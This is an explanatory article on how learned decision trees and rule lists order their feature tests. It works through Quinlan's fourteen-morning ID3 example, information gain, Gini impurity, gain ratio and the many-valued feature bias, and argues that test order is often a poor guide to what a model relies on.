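# The order in which learned classifiers test features, and what it shows about their interpretability

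## What does it mean for a classifier to test features in an order?

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into classes. It might sort patients into "high risk" and "low risk", or photographs of birds into species. It works from features, which are recorded properties of a case, such as a patient's age or the colour of a bird's belly. People write some classifiers by hand. Others are built by a learner, a program that works from a training set of cases whose classes are already known.

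Many classifiers work by testing one feature at a time. The result of each test determines what the classifier does next, either another test or a prediction. The order in which a trained classifier runs its tests on a case is its evaluation order. Different orders can often implement exactly the same decision rule. When they can, people who read the evaluation order as a line of reasoning, which it resembles and is often taken to be, are partly seeing the procedure and not the rule.

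### A tree for Saturday mornings

The best-known classifier of this kind is the decision tree, and a much-used small example comes from Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*. He describes fourteen Saturday mornings by four features: outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature (hot, mild or cool), humidity (high or normal) and wind (yes or no). Each morning is either suitable or unsuitable for some activity that he leaves unspecified. His program, ID3, produced this tree from them:

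- Test the outlook.
  - If sunny, test the humidity. High: unsuitable. Normal: suitable.
  - If overcast, predict suitable.
  - If rain, test the wind. Windy: unsuitable. Not windy: suitable.

The first test, on outlook, is the root of the tree. The five end points that give predictions are its leaves, and the sequence of tests applied to a case is that case's path. A rainy, mild, humid and windy morning goes through two tests. The answer at the root is "rain", which leads to the wind test, and the answer there is "yes", which leads to a leaf with the prediction "unsuitable". Humidity isn't tested on this path, although on a sunny morning high humidity would have determined the prediction. The tree never tests temperature. An overcast morning gets its prediction after one test.

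Quinlan traces this family of learners to the Concept Learning System of Hunt, Marin and Stone (1966), which looked several tests ahead to limit the costs of measuring features and making mistakes. He developed ID3 from it in response to a chess problem. ID3 dropped the lookahead and chose the test that gained the most information at each step. A learner that picks the test that looks best at the current step, without considering later steps, is called greedy.

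### Why an even split makes a good opening

The game of twenty questions helps show what makes one test a better first choice than another. One player thinks of an object, and the others try to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. In *Decision trees*, Cafiero (2026) reduces the game to seven animals (parakeet, raven, goldfish, shark, dog, cat, horse) and gives three sets of questions that can each identify the animal and have no question in common. One set opens with "Does it have feathers?", which separates two animals from five. Another opens with "Does it have four legs?", which separates three from four.

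That small difference changes how many questions are needed. After a "no" to feathers, five animals remain, and two more yes-or-no questions have only four possible combinations of answers, so some animals must take four questions in all. After the question about legs, at most four animals remain, so three questions in all are always enough. Averaged over the seven animals, the legs tree takes 20/7 questions, or about 2.86, and the feathers tree takes 3, which is the lowest average possible for any tree that starts with feathers.

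In *Twenty questions and conditional probability*, Cook gives "Is the person left-handed?" as an example of a bad first question. The likely answer is "no", which is also the worst case because it rules out only about a tenth of the possibilities. A question that splits the possibilities evenly rules out half of them whatever the answer. Twenty such questions could distinguish 2<sup>20</sup> objects, a little over a million, and *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) gives this as the origin of the game's name.

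When some objects are more likely than others, a good question splits the probability roughly evenly, rather than the number of objects. Entropy measures the uncertainty about the answer in bits. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) states the classical result that, for a distribution with entropy H, the best strategy needs fewer than H + 1 questions on average. No strategy can average fewer than H. For seven equally likely animals, H is log<sub>2</sub> 7, or about 2.81, so the legs tree, which averages 2.86 questions, has almost no room for improvement.

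A classifier has to find the class of a case, not identify the case itself, so an even split of the cases has little value in itself. Humidity splits Quinlan's fourteen mornings seven and seven, but ID3 still put outlook at the root, partly because all four overcast mornings belong to the same class, "suitable". ID3 chooses the test with the highest information gain, which is the expected fall in entropy about the class from learning the test's answer.

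### Evaluation order, training order and importance

The evaluation order is easy to confuse with the training order, which is the sequence in which the learner selected the tests, and with an importance ranking, which lists features by how much they matter to the predictions.

In a greedily grown tree, the evaluation order matches the training order along any path from root to leaf. ID3 chooses the root, divides the mornings by outlook, and only then looks for a test for each group, so the learner always chooses tests higher on a path first. Tests on different branches have no evaluation order relative to each other, because no morning meets both. The learner can therefore choose humidity for the sunny mornings before or after wind for the rainy ones without affecting any case. Software varies in the order in which it grows branches. According to a question titled *Decision Tree Regressor*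 on the mailing list of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the library grows a tree depth first by default and best first if the user caps the number of leaves.

Some learners have no meaningful training order. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) builds on CORELS, an algorithm that searches over whole ordered lists of rules and discards large groups of candidates that cannot beat the best list found so far. The resulting list has a top rule, but the algorithm does not fix that rule before considering the rest.

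Readers most often go wrong when they infer features' importance from the order of the tests. An old version of the scikit-learn guide recommends using a feature's depth in a tree to assess its relative importance, because features near the top contribute to the predictions for more cases. This is partly right, since all fourteen mornings reach the outlook test and only five reach the humidity test. But McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, give a small example where it fails. Their rule predicts "yes" only if X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are both true. One tree tests X<sub>1</sub> first and another tests X<sub>2</sub> first, but both give the same prediction on every possible input. Gini importance, a standard score that adds up the fall in class mixture at every split on a feature, is higher for X<sub>2</sub> in the tree that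 tests X<sub>1</sub> first. The later feature therefore gets the higher score, and swapping the tests reverses the ranking without changing the rule. McTavish and colleagues write that a tree corresponds both to a classifier and to one particular way of evaluating it.

### Fixed, branching and case-by-case orders

The simplest evaluation order is a single list that applies to every case. Rivest introduced classifiers of this form in 1987, as *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) recounts; the usual names are decision list and rule list. The classifier goes down a chain of if-then rules, the first rule whose condition holds gives the prediction, and a default at the bottom catches everyone else. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* prints one that sorts people into high and low income:

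1. Capital gains of at least 5,119: high.
2. Otherwise, single: low.
3. Otherwise, private-sector job and bachelor's degree: high.
4. Otherwise, master's degree or doctorate: high.
5. Otherwise, capital loss between 1,882 and 1,978: high.
6. Otherwise: low.

Unlike with X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, the order of the rules affects the predictions here. A single person with a doctorate and no capital gains is classified as "low" because the rule on marital status comes before the rule on higher degrees. If those two rules are swapped, the same person is classified as "high". The order is therefore part of the decision rule, and changing it while keeping the same predictions requires rewriting the conditions. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) shows that each rule in an unordered decision set has to stand alone, so where a list can finish with "otherwise, no", the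 set must spell out "if neither x<sub>1</sub> nor x<sub>2</sub>, then no".

A fixed order does not mean that every case takes the same number of tests. Wegwarth, Balzer and colleagues (2026), in *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, used the records of 61,150 surgical patients in Berlin to build a list-like tree for predicting delirium after an operation. It has three tests: age, a standard grade of the patient's physical status, and whether the surgery is on the locomotor system. Every test has an exit, so the average patient needs only 1.5 of them. (The predictions are modest. The tree catches 32% of the delirium cases and correctly clears 85% of the other patients.)

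In a general decision tree, which feature is tested next can depend on the results of earlier tests. Quinlan's tree tests outlook, then humidity on sunny mornings or wind on rainy ones, so no single list of features describes its order. Humidity comes neither before nor after wind, because the tree never tests both on the same morning.

A classifier can also choose the order separately for each case. Information pursuit picks each next question by its information gain given the answers so far. In *Interpretable by Design*, Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022) compute only the branch that the case follows, rather than the whole tree. Sorting news items by topic took about 199 questions on average, a depth they say standard trees cannot reach because of memory limits. The first question is the same for every case because there are no earlier answers yet, as *Conformal Information Pursuit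 for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Since the whole tree is never built, nobody can inspect it in advance, as they could an ordinary tree. Fixed and case-by-case orders both remain in use. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) computes one sequence of features for all cases, and contrasts this with work that trains a policy to choose features for each case.

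### A score with no order

A linear score multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. It has no evaluation order, because the total is the same whichever term is added first. In *FFTrees*, Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) compare such a score with a three-test tree for heart disease by applying both to one patient, a 65-year-old woman. Her heart scan is normal, so the tree moves on to her type of chest pain. She has atypical angina, so the tree classifies her as "low risk" and stops before its last test, which uses the number of major blood vessels that show up under a type of X-ray.

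The score is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and it needs her sex, chest pain, blood pressure and vessel count before it gives any result. Her terms for sex and chest pain are zero. With one visible vessel and a blood pressure of 120 (inferred from the reported result), the sum is −2.76 + 0.02 × 120 + 1.24 × 1 = 0.88. This gives a probability of 70.7%, which is "high risk" at a threshold of 50%. Without the vessel term, the sum would be −0.36 and the probability about 41%, below the threshold. Any feature in a linear score can outweigh the others in this way, whereas features below the exit in a tree can't change the prediction.

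The formula does not specify an order for adding its terms. A person could add them one at a time and stop once the rest could not change the outcome, but that person would have to choose the order.

### What readers want from an order

People read a tree partly to learn what the model relies on. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* retells a well-known case from the 1984 book that introduced the CART method. Researchers in San Diego had recorded 19 variables for each of 215 heart-attack patients, and the learner reduced these to three questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heart rhythm. The column concludes that these three factors play an important role in survival. It bases this conclusion on which questions appear in the tree, not on their order, and extends it from the model to the patients with little discussion.

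The path a case takes through the tests may also explain why the model decided that case as it did. In *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025), the history of questions and answers is both the basis for the prediction and its explanation. This works only if the reader understands the questions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show a tree for bird photographs in which a neural network has learned the test at each step. Anyone can trace a photograph's path through the tree, but no evident property separates the pictures that go left at the root from those that go right, so the path explains very little.

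People also hope to recognise an expert's reasoning in the order of the tests. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the triage tree that the New York City Fire Department used on the morning of September 11, 2001. Its first question is whether the person can walk, and anyone who can goes straight into the group that does not need urgent help. A rescuer can see why that makes sense without any statistics. *The power of simplicity* describes the opposite case, at a Michigan hospital where doctors were sending about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only about 25% belonged there. A chart of some 50 probabilities, used with a pocket calculator, made better allocations, but the doctors disliked using a tool they did not understand, and two researchers replaced it with a tree of three questions.

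*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds no universal consensus on a technical definition of interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) distinguishes two properties that people often conflate. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work out its output by hand, and decomposable if a person can analyse each part on its own. Small trees are simulatable, and linear scores are decomposable because each weight gives the direction and size of one feature's contribution.

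For questions about test order, a workable definition is that a model is interpretable to the extent that a person can correctly learn from it what it relies on, why it decided a given case as it did, and whether its reasoning resembles an expert's. Simulatability does not guarantee that what the person learns is correct. A person can trace both trees for X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> without error and still get opposite ideas from them about which feature the decision starts from.

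## How does a tree learner choose its first test?

A learner that builds a tree for X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> has to put one of them at the root, and its method of choosing determines which feature a reader will think the decision starts from. In principle, it could list every tree that fits the training set and keep the best one. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain that learners of this kind don't do so because there are too many candidate trees and there seemed to be no efficient way to find the best. ID3 is greedy, so it scores only the tests available at the current step and takes the best. The order in which the finished tree tests features is a by-product of applying one formula repeatedly to smaller and smaller sets of cases.

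### Entropy and information gain

ID3's formula starts from entropy, the uncertainty about the class in bits. If a fraction p of the cases in a set S belong to one class and the rest belong to the other, the entropy of S is

H(S) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − p)

With more than two classes, the sum has one such term for each class. Entropy is 0 when every case has the same class (0 × log 0 counts as 0). With two classes, it is 1 bit when they are equally common. It rises steeply at first, and is already 0.47 bits when one case in ten belongs to the other class.

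A test A divides S into groups S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub> and so on, one for each answer. Its information gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

gain(A) = H(S) − Σ<sub>i</sub> (|S<sub>i</sub>| / |S|) × H(S<sub>i</sub>)

H(S), the entropy before the test, is the same for every test on the same cases, so the test with the highest gain is also the one that leaves the least entropy. *Approximating splits for decision trees quickly in sparse data streams* (2026) describes the learner's task as finding the test that leaves the least entropy.

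### The fourteen mornings, worked through

Nine of Quinlan's fourteen Saturday mornings are suitable and five are unsuitable. Their entropy is

−(9/14) log<sub>2</sub> (9/14) − (5/14) log<sub>2</sub> (5/14) = 0.4098 + 0.5305 = 0.940 bits

Now take outlook, which divides the mornings into three groups.

- Sunny: five mornings, two suitable and three unsuitable. The entropy is −(2/5) log<sub>2</sub> (2/5) − (3/5) log<sub>2</sub> (3/5) = 0.971.
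- Overcast: four mornings, all suitable. The entropy is 0.
- Rain: five mornings, three suitable and two unsuitable. The entropy is again 0.971.

The average that remains is (5/14) × 0.971 + (4/14) × 0 + (5/14) × 0.971 = 0.694 bits, so the gain is 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits. The same steps for the other features give these results:

| Feature | Suitable : unsuitable, for each value | Gain (bits) |
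|---|---|---|
| Outlook | sunny 2:3, overcast 4:0, rain 3:2 | 0.246 |
| Humidity | high 3:4, normal 6:1 | 0.151 |
| Wind | yes 3:3, no 6:2 | 0.048 |
| Temperature | hot 2:2, mild 4:2, cool 3:1 | 0.029 |

(The gains are the ones Quinlan prints. He rounded along the way, so an exact calculation puts the first two about a thousandth of a bit higher.)

Outlook becomes the root. A cruder score, the number of mornings that a majority vote in each group gets wrong, would have tied Outlook with Humidity at four errors each. Outlook has the higher gain because its errors all fall among the sunny and rainy mornings, two in each group, and its third group is pure.

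*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a dissertation, gives a similar example using twenty passengers of the *Titanic*. Of the sixteen older passengers, four survived. Splitting these sixteen by fare doesn't change the number of errors, because most people in both groups died and the prediction for each stays the same. The split does lower entropy, because the odds of survival differ between the two groups. A learner that counted errors would therefore stop there, while ID3, which uses entropy, also tests the fare.

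After the root, the learner chooses a test for each group of mornings separately. The sunny group has an entropy of 0.971. Humidity removes all of it, because the three humid mornings are unsuitable and the other two are suitable. Temperature comes second, with a gain of 0.571. Both hot mornings are unsuitable and the cool one is suitable, but the two mild ones differ. Wind has a gain of only 0.020.

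The ranking is different in the rainy group. The three calm mornings are suitable and the two windy ones are not, so testing wind gains the full 0.971, while testing humidity or temperature gains 0.020. The overcast group is already pure and becomes a leaf.

So humidity comes next on one branch and wind on another, even though wind had less than a third of humidity's gain at the root. Wind's gain of 0.048 was an average over mornings where it hardly matters and mornings where it alone determines the class, and the gain at the root can badly understate how useful such a feature is. A University of Regina tutorial runs C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, on a golf version of the fourteen cases, and the resulting tree has the same layout.

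### The Gini criterion

CART, the other classic tree method, scores tests with Gini impurity. For classes with proportions p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, this is

Gini(S) = 1 − Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup>

*VPID* (2026), which uses CART to detect network intrusions, interprets Gini impurity in the usual way, as the probability that a case picked at random from a set would be mislabeled if its label were chosen at random in proportion to the set's classes. CART chooses the split that leaves the lowest weighted average impurity, as ID3 chooses the test that leaves the lowest weighted average entropy.

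For the fourteen mornings, the impurity is 1 − (9/14)<sup>2</sup> − (5/14)<sup>2</sup> = 0.459. The sunny and rainy groups each have an impurity of 1 − (2/5)<sup>2</sup> − (3/5)<sup>2</sup> = 0.48, and the overcast group has none. Testing outlook therefore lowers the average impurity by 0.116, to (10/14) × 0.48 = 0.343. Testing humidity lowers it by 0.092, wind by 0.031 and temperature by 0.019, so the ranking is the same as before.

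CART allows only two branches at each split, so it has to group outlook's three values. The best grouping separates overcast from the other two and reduces impurity by only 0.102. That is still more than humidity's reduction, but by a much smaller margin than with the three-way split.

Entropy and Gini impurity both belong to the Tsallis entropy family, which *A Hybrid Tsallis–Polarization Impurity Measure for Decision Trees* (Lansiaux, Jairi and Zgaya-Biau, 2026) defines as (1 − Σ p<sub>k</sub><sup>α</sup>) / (α − 1). Setting α to 2 gives Gini impurity, and letting α approach 1 gives entropy, apart from the unit. The two can still rank tests differently, because entropy gives more weight to a small pure group. Suppose a tree learner must choose between two tests on forty cases, twenty in each class. The first test isolates five cases of one class and leaves the other 35 together, 15 of that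 class and 20 of the other. The second splits the cases into two groups of twenty, with the classes at 14 to 6 in one and 6 to 14 in the other. Information gain is higher for the first test (0.138 against 0.119), but the fall in Gini impurity is higher for the second (0.080 against 0.071).

How often this happens in practice is not well documented. A reply on the forum for the data-mining program RapidMiner cites a paper's conclusion that the two measures disagree only 2% of the time. This figure is second-hand, and the reply does not make clear which cases the percentage is based on.

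Comparisons of the finished trees are easier to find. Lansiaux and colleagues tried 23 measures on seven datasets and got an average accuracy of 90.57% with entropy and 90.20% with Gini impurity. They found no significant difference overall, though seven datasets give such a test little power. (The p-value they report, 0.69, is what their statistic gives for a comparison of seven measures, not 23.)

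Trees grown with different criteria can be about equally accurate but differ in size. *CART-ELC* (2025) compared Gini impurity and information gain on six datasets, using trees whose tests can combine several features. Accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on every dataset. On the housing data, the Gini trees were twice the size of the information-gain trees, while on the iris data the information-gain trees were larger. The choice of criterion therefore makes little difference to someone who only wants predictions, but it can change the tree for someone who reads it.

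### Where thresholds come from

Outlook has three values, but age or blood pressure can have hundreds. Most tree learners turn such a feature into yes-or-no tests of the form "is it above t?" The learner sorts the distinct values in the current group and takes the midpoint of each neighbouring pair as a possible threshold t. It then scores each threshold as a separate test.

Suppose six patients are aged 34, 41, 47, 58, 66 and 70, and only those aged 58 and 70 are at high risk. The entropy is 0.918 bits, and there are five thresholds to try:

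| Threshold | 37.5 | 44 | 52.5 | 62 | 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (bits) | 0.109 | 0.252 | 0.459 | 0.044 | 0.317 |

The learner keeps 52.5 as the threshold for age and compares its gain of 0.459 with the gains of the other features. It can test the same feature again further down the path with a different threshold. Here, the three patients over 52.5 are still a mix of classes, so the learner might well test age again.

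A numeric feature with n distinct values can be split at n − 1 thresholds. A feature with n unordered categories, such as blood group, can be divided into two sets in 2<sup>n−1</sup> − 1 ways, according to *Improving the precision of classification trees* (Loh, 2009). That is 7 ways for four categories and 524,287 for twenty. With only two classes, the learner can use a shortcut that Loh takes from the CART book. The learner sorts the categories by the share of their cases that belong to the first class, and one of the n − 1 cuts in that order is sure to be the best of all the possible divisions.

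The shortcut saves time. It doesn't change the fact that some features get one chance to score well and others get half a million.

### The patient's age, and other features with many values

Quinlan recounts a medical problem on which Ivan Bratko's group tried choosing tests by information gain. The feature with the highest gain was "age of patient", recorded in nine ranges, but specialists judged it less relevant than other features. The specialists may have been mistaken about what predicts the disease. But the same disagreement arose on other tasks, and in 1984 Kononenko, Bratko and Roskar suggested that it arose because information gain favours features with many values.

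Quinlan argued that they were right. Splitting one value of a feature into two never lowers the feature's gain, and leaves it unchanged only if both halves have exactly the same mix of classes. This is because the entropy curve bends downwards, so the average entropy of two parts can't exceed the entropy of the whole.

The effect appears in the fourteen mornings if we split the five rainy ones into the first three in the table and the last two, a meaningless distinction. The first three contain two suitable mornings and one unsuitable, and the last two contain one of each, so the gain of outlook rises by 0.007 bits. In a real dataset, splitting a feature's values more finely almost always creates accidental imbalances like this one, and the formula counts them all as information.

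At the extreme, Quinlan imagines a feature with so many random values that no two cases are likely to share one. The row numbers of his table would have the same effect. Testing the row number puts each morning in its own group, so every group is pure and the gain is the full 0.940 bits, almost four times that of outlook. The resulting tree has one test and fourteen leaves, and it classifies the training set perfectly but has no branch for a new morning.

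### The gain ratio

Quinlan's correction divides the gain by the entropy of the test's own answer, ignoring the classes:

IV(A) = −Σ<sub>i</sub> (|S<sub>i</sub>| / |S|) × log<sub>2</sub> (|S<sub>i</sub>| / |S|)

gain ratio(A) = gain(A) / IV(A)

The gain ratio divides a test's information gain by the information in its answer (IV), so a test scores higher when more of that information concerns the class. Outlook splits the mornings into groups of 5, 4 and 5, which gives an IV of 1.577 bits and a gain ratio of 0.246 / 1.577 = 0.156. Humidity splits them 7 and 7, so its IV is exactly 1 bit and its gain ratio equals its gain, 0.151. Outlook is still the first test, but its lead is only 0.005 in gain ratio, compared with 0.095 bits in gain. If two or three mornings in the sample had been different, humidity could plausibly have come first.

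The ratio has its own weakness. If nearly all cases give the same answer, the denominator, IV, is close to zero, and the ratio can be large for a test that achieves very little. If there had been thunder on only one of the fourteen mornings, an unsuitable one, thunder would have a gain of 0.113 bits and an IV of 0.371. Its ratio would be 0.305, nearly twice that of outlook.

Quinlan anticipated this and compared gain ratios only among features with average or better gain. The average gain of the five features, including thunder, is 0.118, and thunder's gain is just below that, so it is excluded.

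The safeguard works less well against the row number. The row number's IV is log<sub>2</sub> 14, or 3.81 bits, and its gain ratio is 0.247, so on this small table it still beats outlook. On the ratio alone, outlook would overtake it once there were about 65 mornings in the same proportions. But the row number's gain of 0.940 also raises the average gain of the five features to 0.283, above outlook's gain, which disqualifies every real feature however many mornings there are. In practice people delete identifiers before training, but this only helps with features that someone recognises as identifiers.

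The gain ratio did well in Quinlan's own experiments. On a chess problem with 551 positions and 39 two-valued features, it produced a tree of 143 nodes, while the smallest previously known tree had 175. He was less satisfied with features that have many values, because even when one of them is a good choice for the root, it splits the training set into small subsets, leaving the learner little data in each. *Information gain ratio correction* (2018) proposes a further adjustment that makes splits more balanced.

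### Two-way tests and the best of many tries

Kononenko and his colleagues had dealt differently with the bias in favour of features with many values, by requiring every test to have two outcomes. Their program chose the best subset of a feature's values, then sent cases with those values down one branch and the rest down the other. Quinlan agreed that binary tests rule out this bias.

Later work shows that he was wrong about this. Binary tests remove the advantage he analysed, which came from having many branches, but features with many values keep another advantage because the learner can divide them in more ways. A learner that tries all 524,287 ways of dividing twenty categories into two groups and keeps the best one will usually find a division that looks informative, even if the feature is pure noise. A two-valued noise feature can be divided in only one way. Loh describes the bias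 as a general property of methods that search exhaustively for the best split, and names CART and C4.5 among them.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested this with simulated data in which every feature was generated independently of the class. Each dataset had 120 cases, each randomly assigned to one of two classes with equal probability. Of the five features, one was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The researchers trained random forests on these data. A random forest is a collection of trees, each grown on a resampled version of the data, with a random subset of features available at each split. They counted how often the trees split on each feature, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

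An unbiased learner would have chosen all five features equally often. Forests of CART-style trees with binary splits chose the features with more categories clearly more often. A second kind of forest, built from trees that choose features by a statistical test, chose all five equally often, but only when each tree got a random 63.2% of the cases, drawn without replacement. The preference for many categories returned under the more common method of drawing 120 cases with replacement. So the sampling scheme can produce the bias even if the trees are unbiased.

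The simulation isolates the bias by making every feature useless. A learner would often choose a strong real feature despite the bias. The bias is a greater concern when features have closer scores, as outlook and humidity do.

### Choosing the feature before the split

The trees in that second kind of forest come from *Unbiased recursive partitioning* (Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis, 2004), which describes two long-known problems with exhaustive search. The first is overfitting, where the tree keeps splitting until it fits accidents of the training set. Pruning (cutting back branches afterwards) can solve this. The second is a bias towards features with many possible splits. Pruning doesn't remove this bias, which Hothorn and colleagues think seriously harms the tree's interpretability.

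Their remedy, the conditional inference tree, chooses the feature first and then the split. For each feature, the learner measures the association with the class and compares it with what arises when the class labels are shuffled at random. A feature with twenty categories will show a strong association by chance, but it will do so in the shuffled data too, so its many categories give it no advantage. The learner picks the feature with the strongest evidence that its association is not due to chance, and stops if no feature has enough. It then looks for the best split on that feature alone.

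*Regression Trees with Unbiased Variable Selection and Interaction Detection* (Loh, 2002) introduced GUIDE, a method for predicting numbers that applies the same principle with chi-square tests. A chi-square test compares the counts in a table with the counts expected by chance alone. Loh's 2009 method for predicting classes cuts each numeric feature into three or four intervals and tabulates them against the classes. It converts the test results to a common scale, so that tables of different sizes are comparable, and picks the feature with the largest value. It then discards the intervals and uses the Gini criterion to choose the split on that feature.

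Quinlan mentions a 1985 proposal by Hart to put at the root the feature whose irrelevance a chi-square test rejects with the most confidence. On the fourteen mornings, outlook has a chi-square statistic of 3.5 and humidity 2.8. But outlook has three values, and a table with more cells tends to stray further from its expected counts by chance. Once the test allows for that, a result as strong as outlook's would occur by chance about 17% of the time, and one as strong as humidity's about 9%, so this criterion puts humidity first.

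The sample is too small for the test. Hart noted that the test needs expected counts above four, but the number of unsuitable overcast mornings expected by chance is only 1.4. Quinlan used the same test to keep irrelevant features out of the tree, and suggested a confidence level of 99%. Neither outlook nor humidity comes close to that level, so a learner with this safeguard would produce a single leaf labeled "suitable" from the famous example.

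Pruning and stopping rules can hide the bias when the data contain no signal. *Variable Importance Scores* (2021) shuffled the outcomes in a COVID dataset 1,000 times, and both the conditional inference tree and RPART, an implementation of CART, returned trees with no splits every time. This result has less bearing on a dataset with some real signal, where the tree does split and can choose a many-valued feature over a better one.

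Loh stresses that choosing features without bias guarantees neither accuracy nor the ability to identify the features that matter. In his example, QUEST, an earlier unbiased method, was applied to survey data that grouped 412 women into three classes by their experience with mammograms. It split the data once and never predicted one of the classes. *The power of unbiased recursive partitioning* compares GUIDE, conditional inference trees and a third method on trees with a single split, and finds that their ability to detect a real effect depends heavily on how their statistical tests measure fit. Tests that reduced this measure to two categories did much worse in many scenarios.

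Loh also explains why biased learners have stayed in use for so long. If a learner tests the wrong feature first, it may still find a good split further down the tree, so the bias mostly affects the order of the tests and hardly affects the accuracy of the predictions.

### What the software does by default

Most people who grow a tree today use an exhaustive search with the Gini criterion, often without having chosen either. The documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.tree.DecisionTreeClassifier* lists "gini" as the default criterion, with "entropy" as an alternative, and the best split at each node as the default strategy. Lansiaux and colleagues describe Gini impurity as the default in many implementations because it takes little computation. R packages such as party and partykit offer statistical selection of features, but users have to seek them out.

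According to the parameter description reproduced on OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning experiments, the library also shuffles the features before each split and picks at random among equally good splits. Two runs on the same data can therefore give different trees, which may test features in a different order, unless the user fixes the seed of the random number generator.

Quinlan's fourteen mornings contain such a tie. Suppose each value of outlook and temperature becomes a separate yes-or-no feature, a common way of preparing categories for software that expects numbers. With binary splits and the Gini criterion, the root tests whether the morning is overcast, and the best test for all the other mornings is humidity. On rainy mornings, this tree tests humidity before wind, whereas Quinlan's tree doesn't test humidity at all.

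Further down the tree, two windy mornings with normal humidity are left. One is sunny, mild and suitable, and the other is rainy, cool and unsuitable. Outlook and temperature separate them equally well, so chance decides which one the program tests. If the program tests outlook, the finished tree agrees with Quinlan's on all 36 possible kinds of morning, but if it tests temperature, the two trees disagree on three.

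## Is the most informative test the best one to make first?

Choosing the most informative test at each step worked well on Quinlan's data for fourteen mornings, where it produced a small tree with no errors on the training set. But information gain measures only what a test reveals about the class by itself. Several tests can determine the class together even if each reveals nothing alone, and a learner that scores tests one at a time has no basis for choosing them first.

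### Two coins and a weak hint

Toss two fair coins, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The class Y is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or. A third feature, X<sub>3</sub>, is a weak hint that agrees with Y 60% of the time, whatever the coins show. Twenty cases are enough to reproduce these proportions exactly:

| X<sub>1</sub> | X<sub>2</sub> | Y | Cases with X<sub>3</sub> = 1 | Cases with X<sub>3</sub> = 0 |
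|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The classes are equally common, so the entropy is 1 bit. Testing X<sub>1</sub> gives two groups of ten cases, each split evenly between the classes, so it gains no information. Testing X<sub>2</sub> gains none either. Testing X<sub>3</sub> gives two groups of ten, each split six to four. Each group has an entropy of 0.971 bits, so X<sub>3</sub> has a gain of 0.029 bits and a greedy learner puts it at the root.

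A second test doesn't make the greedy tree more accurate. In the group with X<sub>3</sub> = 1, six of the ten cases have Y = 1, and testing either coin next leaves that share at 60%. The two-level greedy tree is therefore right 60% of the time. A tree that tests X<sub>1</sub> and then X<sub>2</sub> gains 0 bits from the first test and the full 1 bit from the second, so it is always right.

A learner that requires a positive gain would stop after X<sub>3</sub>. One that keeps splitting without a gain could test both coins and reach perfect accuracy with eight leaves, although four are enough. This larger tree gives the same prediction as the four-leaf tree on every possible input, and its root tests X<sub>3</sub>, which doesn't affect any of its predictions.

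*Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) explains that every impurity measure gives zero gain here, because the class proportions are the same on both sides of the split. If the class is the exclusive-or of two of n features, a greedy learner may build a tree with on the order of 2<sup>n</sup> leaves before it does better than guessing.

In a real sample, the coins would show small gains by chance. With 100 cases, a two-valued feature with no true gain shows a gain of about 0.007 bits on average, so the hint would usually still be tested first.

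### How bad can greedy trees get?

Comparing whole trees instead of single tests would remedy this, but it takes a lot of computation. Finding the best tree within a size limit is NP-hard, a result that van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, credit to Hyafil and Rivest (1976). Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Greedy learning avoids this search, but Garey and Graham showed in 1974 that it can produce trees arbitrarily larger than the best one.

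Blanc, Lange and Tan studied how much larger than the smallest tree a learner's tree can be if it tests the most influential feature first. A feature's influence is the probability that flipping its value changes the class. In the coin example, flipping either coin always changes Y, so X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> have an influence of 1 and this learner builds the four-leaf tree. If the smallest exact tree for a rule has s leaves and the learner may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, its tree has at most s<sup>O(log(s/ε) log(1/ε))</sup> leaves. For a fixed ε, this bound grows faster than any fixed power of s but much more slowly than 2<sup>s</sup>. Some rules do require that kind of growth, and if no errors are allowed, the learner's tree can be exponentially larger than the smallest one.

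These guarantees are hard to use in practice. To measure influence, a learner has to choose an input, flip one feature and find out the class of the changed input, but a training set contains only the cases that someone recorded. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) calls this a serious limit on the result's practical relevance. It adds that the guarantee holds only if a tree with s leaves computes the rule exactly.

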